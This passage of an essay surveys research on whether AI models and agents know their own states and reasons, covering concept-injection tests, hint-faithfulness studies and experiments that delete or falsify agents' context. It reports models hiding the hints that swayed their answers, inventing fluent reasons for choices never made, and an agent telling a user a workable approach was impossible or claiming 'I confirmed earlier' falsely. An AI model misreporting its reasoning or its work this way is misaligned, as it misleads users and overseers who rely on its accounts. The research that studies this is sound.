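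These results needn't conflict, because explaining an answer one has just given is a different task from predicting what one would do. But the advantage may not come from looking inward. The same learned habits shape a model's explanations and its other answers, so the two may match for that reason alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on the workings of AI models, concludes that models have privileged access to themselves in some tasks, but not universally or reliably. In one of its negative examples, models were no better at predicting their own temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is) than at predicting other models'. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) explains that this comparison is needed because a model can guess that its temperature was high by reading its own strange sentence, as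 any other reader could.

Researchers can rule out that kind of reading by changing a model's internal states directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they told a model that they might insert a "thought", and on some trials they added the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, such as writing in capital letters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an inserted thought and named it correctly. It reported the thought before the insertion had affected its writing, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own words.

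A model must name the inserted concept and also report an insertion more often when there is one than when there isn't. Naming it is not enough on its own because, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out, if researchers strengthen the pattern for "bread" near the end of a model's processing, it is unsurprising that the model writes "bread". A model that doesn't report an insertion may still have detected it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues found that the model Qwen-32B usually denied that anyone had inserted a concept, although its internal activity showed signs of detecting it. When they first gave it a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, the rate at which it reported insertions rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

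These experiments are the best evidence that a model can report something about its own state without inferring it from its behaviour. But the inserted concepts, such as bread or capital letters, weren't the model's reasons for doing anything, so a correct report shows awareness of a state without showing that the model knows why it is acting.

Tests that use cues come closer to examining a model's reasons. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a misleading hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the model switches to the hinted answer but its written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions the hint. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which the hint is part of the question's technical labelling. Two models answer correctly without the hint and wrongly with it, but only the one with special training acknowledges the hint.

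A researcher can give one model the same question with and without a cue and see which answers change, which avoids the main weakness of Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study. But a mention of the cue doesn't prove that the model's reasoning describes the cue's influence accurately. *Lie to Me* (2026) therefore counts a cue as acknowledged only if the reasoning treats it as a reason for the answer, and not if the model mentions it just to dismiss it. Reasoning that would justify an answer also may not have produced it, so researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

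A model can accurately report the reason for a choice when there is one to retrieve, but it can also invent a fluent explanation when there isn't. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. A person could do this, but the model had made no choice, since every run had the same text and the model was in the same state each time. The researchers then picked an option at random and added it to the text as the model's choice. The model then favoured that option in about 99 per cent of runs, and its explanations justified it. When the researchers instead wrote both a secret choice and a reason for it into the text at the start, the model recovered that reason.

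### Does the record matter to action?

If researchers delete an agent's notes and it then does badly, it may just have lost facts about the world. Suppose an agent booking a ticket has one note about the railway, "the 7.10 is the last train that arrives in time", and another about its own decision, "I decided against the coach because it gets in after the operation". Losing either note could lead the agent to book the wrong ticket, but only the second loss would help much in judging whether it needs an account of itself.

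When an agent loses part of its history by accident, it usually loses both its results and the knowledge that it obtained them. *T1* (2026) reports a training run in which 98.3 per cent of attempts to write a full summary of the history failed. The agents kept only a short fragment, repeated work they had already done, and took 30 turns on average instead of 22.

Other experiments remove one kind of record and keep the other. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) hid old observations, such as file contents, from programming agents. In most cases this cut costs by more than half, with no significant drop in the share of problems the agents solved. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deleted much of an agent's past reasoning but kept its actions and observations. Over 260 tasks, the agent's average score rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718, but the whole gain came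 from security tasks, and its programming score fell.

Wang and colleagues also stopped an agent at particular points and deleted some or all of its reasoning. The effect depended on what other information the agent had. In one case it scored 0.872 with its full history, 0.760 without its latest reasoning and 0.675 without any reasoning. In another, it had already written the relevant code to a file, and deleting its reasoning made no difference. When the researchers hid an error message instead, the agent ran the command again and got the same message. It could recover missing information about its environment by checking again, but it couldn't do this for a plan recorded only in the deleted reasoning. Deleting the reasoning removed more than the agent's account of itself, though, because the reasoning also contained conclusions about the task.

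*CompAct-Bench* (2026) finds a similar difference between programming and searching for information. A programming agent that loses its working text can still see its progress in the files, while a search agent has most of its evidence in that text. So whether an agent appears to need a record can depend on how much of that record its environment keeps, just as the cards on the table helped K.C. follow his game.

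The most relevant experiment, reported in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), began with an accident. A simulated user asked an agent to stop stray line breaks from appearing in text copied from a program. In reasoning the user couldn't see, the agent worked out that it could intercept the program's own copying function. Before it wrote any code, its working text grew too long, and the software replaced it with a shorter version. The agent then built something else and told the user that its original approach was impossible. Woolford and Suzuki reran the session many times from just before the text was shortened, changing only what the agent could read afterwards.

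| What the agent had after the cut | Runs that kept to the original approach |
|---|---|
| Its full history, with no cut | 15 of 15 |
| Its own visible words in order, and a tool for looking up everything else | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but with no way to recover its earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A short digest, mostly of recent work, and a search tool | 12 of 35 |

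In every version, the agent could still read the program's code, which contained what it needed to work out the approach again, so missing facts can't be the whole explanation. In five of the runs with a model-written summary, the agent rediscovered the crucial fact and still concluded that the approach was impossible. With the full history, the agent raised the same sort of doubt in six runs and each time settled it in favour of the original approach. The other agents had lost the record that they had already considered and answered this doubt.

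In the third row of the table, the agent is like the woman who finds her half-packed bag and works out where she must be going. It couldn't recover the passage in which it had made its decision, but it could read what it had said and done next, and that was often enough for it to stay with its original approach. Among runs that reread the relevant code, 65 of the 76 that had already mentioned the original approach kept to it, compared with 38 of the other 86.

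These results all come from one programming task, and Woolford designed the most successful of the shortening methods. The experiment also doesn't separate an agent's account from its intention, since the decision and the record of it disappeared together.

### False records

The summaries could also mislead. In 26 of the 35 summaries it wrote, the model stated flatly that the original approach couldn't work, though the agent had concluded the opposite. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed. Woolford and Suzuki compare this to choice blindness. With the first model they tested, the wording of the summary had no clear link to what the agent did next. With a second model, GPT-6.1 Terra, every summary presented the work as a finished investigation, and the agent abandoned its approach in all 20 runs.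 When it could read its own earlier words instead, it kept to the approach in 14 of 20 runs.

Whether a record is marked as one's own can matter as much as what it contains. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) let models reconsider a question after answering it. A model that could see its earlier answer tended to stick to it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from another model. It then changed its answer in 33.2 per cent of cases with the earlier answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden. The information was the same, so the difference came from attributing the answer to itself. This attribution is the "who" of a running account, though here it only made the model less likely to change its answer.

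A model might accept a false record just to be agreeable. To check for this, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) designed a choice blindness test with three versions. In the first, the experimenter calmly tells the model that it chose the answer it had rejected. In the second, he reports its choice correctly but urges it to change its mind. In the third, he reports its choice correctly and applies no pressure. A researcher who switched an agent's task card halfway through a job would need the same controls.

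Agents also follow bad plans. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a programming agent under eight variations of its plan. The standard plan and regular reminders both helped the agent solve more problems, but it did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. *Beyond Semantic Organization* (2026) found that agents which didn't check their summaries of finished steps based later decisions on errors. Removing the agents' ability to go back and correct a failed step lowered their success rate by 4.0 to 5.2 percentage points on two kinds of task. These studies show that records affect what agents do, but the records were mostly instructions and progress notes, which may not include the reasons for each step.

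### Removing only the reason

None of these experiments took away an agent's reason and left everything else in place. It would be fairly easy to do, because researchers can copy software. Suppose an agent is renaming two hundred photographs, and its instructions give one of four purposes: an exhibition, an insurance claim, a family album or a police inquiry. The work is the same for each. After fifty photographs, the researchers stop the agent and make four copies:

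1. They ask the first copy why it is renaming the photographs.
2. They ask the second copy nothing, but mention that the gallery has cancelled the exhibition.
3. They delete the purpose from the third copy's text, leave the instruction to rename the photographs, and give it the same news.
4. They delete an equally long passage about the photographs from the fourth copy's text, and give it the same news.

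Suppose the purpose was the exhibition. If the second and fourth copies stop to ask whether to continue and the third carries on, the record of the reason caused the difference. The third copy would have kept its intention but lost its account of the reason for it, which is hard to arrange in a person with brain damage. It would probably rename the other 150 photographs without a mistake. That would be evidence that an agent can carry out a plan without knowing the reason for it, but can't tell when to give the plan up.

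Copying also removes two problems with testing people. Asking the first copy a question can't remind the second of its task, and the researchers can run as many trials as they like. But for the comparison to be fair, the observer must see only the renamed files. Another model that also read the first copy's text would answer the question as well as the agent, so the self-knowledge margin would be zero even though the agent was keeping an account and using it.

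To complete a double dissociation, researchers would need an agent that keeps track of its reasons but can't tell stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues took a first step in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). They found components in three models that were more active the more story-like a text was. When they switched off some of these components in two of the models, the models' writing became less story-like, and the drop was larger than when they switched off the same number of randomly chosen components. This also made the writing worse in general and had mixed effects on the models' tendency to make things up. Liu and colleagues tested how well the models finished stories and answered questions, but nobody seems to have tried the same thing on an agent in the middle of a job.

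### Agents with stories built in

*Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives in Autonomous Agents*, by Kronsted, Neemeh and colleagues, extends LIDA, a general design for minds in which an agent repeatedly perceives, attends and chooses an action. In a person, each cycle would take less than half a second or so. To explain how such an agent could pursue something for months, the paper adds *distal intentions*, which are goals the agent can't fulfil immediately, such as saving for a car. It also adds a self-narrative, which explains why the agent did what it did. When the agent considers buying a concert ticket, its narrative can supply arguments for and against. One argument for buying the ticket might be that the agent is the kind of person who values experiences more than savings.

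This design shows how a story could guide action, but not that one is necessary. Because the goal and the narrative are separate, a builder could remove the narrative and see whether the agent still saved for the car. Much of the narrative is also closer to a life story than to a running account. An agent could stop thinking of itself as someone who values experiences and still know that it was saving money, and what for.

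Sengers (2004), in *Schizophrenia and Narrative in Artificial Agents*, noticed that when designers built foraging, sleeping and hunting as separate behaviours, their creatures jumped from one to another for no visible reason. People make sense of behaviour by turning it into a story, so she designed a system, the Expressivator, to give observers cues about how one behaviour leads to the next. For example, a creature might glance at a dark sky before running for shelter. The story is in the mind of the person watching, whereas Dennett's robot produced a story of its own. The creature could look thoughtful by following a fixed rule to glance up before it runs, without keeping any record of why it ran.

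The closest proposal to a test of continuity in AI systems mixes a running account with the ability to construct stories. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) lists five requirements for a lasting identity: memory tied to a situation, persistent goals, self-correction, a stable style and a consistent role. Natangelo argues that language models fail because they rebuild their context from scratch for every reply. This is true of a model on its own, but an agent with stored plans and notes can keep some of that context. Persistent goals and self-correction are close to a running account, but a stable style and a consistent role are closer to storytelling, since a novelist can give both to an invented character. The test is a conceptual framework, so a researcher would still have to turn it into tasks and scores.

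### What a pass would show

Suppose the agent renaming photographs gives the right reason when asked, stops when the exhibition is cancelled, and does neither once researchers have deleted the reason. It then meets the definition of a running account. It has an up-to-date grasp of what it is doing and why, and it uses that grasp. It also has a minimal grasp of who is doing the job, since it treats the unfinished work as its own. Each copy inherits an intention that a single earlier agent formed, rather like Shoemaker's splitting creatures.

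Where the account is stored affects whether the model has passed the test alone or only together with the program that runs it. If the program puts the checklist back in front of the model at every turn, the model alone may be no better at keeping track than K.C. was at remembering his swimming sessions. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, programs that forced models to keep to their declared plans raised success on one set of tasks from 0.48 to 0.92. The natural conclusion is that the model and the program together acted on a plan. We could say the same of H.C. and her phone, though she set up the reminders herself.

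Some philosophers would deny that even the whole system is an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model isn't an autonomous agent because it isn't the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals, and isn't fully the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They call systems like ChatGPT "interlocutor automata". Barandiaran's earlier proposal counted bacteria as agents, so together these views imply that agency doesn't require an account of oneself, and that software could keep an excellent one without being an agent.

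Someone who follows Davidson could reply that what matters is how a goal causes an action, not where the goal came from. After all, a tester also gave the woman her reason for folding the cloths. But she had her own reasons for taking part and could have left. Barandiaran and Almendros could say that the photograph agent has nothing comparable. The tests can't settle this disagreement, because both sides could accept every result.

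Further tests could examine the criteria Rousse (2026) proposes in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*. He analyses reflective self-consciousness in terms of agency, normativity and unity. A subject makes up its own mind, aims to get things right, and brings its thoughts together in one standpoint. In practice, it has to form commitments, keep them over time, notice conflicts between them, correct mistakes and explain itself to others. Rousse's central question about a language model is whether it revises a commitment because the commitment has proved mistaken, or merely changes state in response to new input.

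Sending only the news about the exhibition wouldn't show whether the agent responds to its reasons, because an agent that stopped whenever it got a message would stop for this one too. So the researchers should also send irrelevant news, such as the cancellation of a different exhibition, and unsupported objections, such as "Are you sure?" An agent that responds to its reasons should carry on in both cases. If it learns that the gallery cancelled the exhibition a week ago, it should also undo other things it did for the same reason, such as ordering fifty frames. An agent that passed these tests would have some of what people rely on when they hold someone responsible, but passing wouldn't show that blaming the agent makes sense or that it could owe anyone an apology.

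None of this would show that the agent was conscious. Rousse separates the capacity to answer for one's commitments from experience. In Rousse's example, a cat that hears a tin opener and expects food has experiences, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence. A software agent might weigh the evidence, cancel the frames and say why without experiencing anything.
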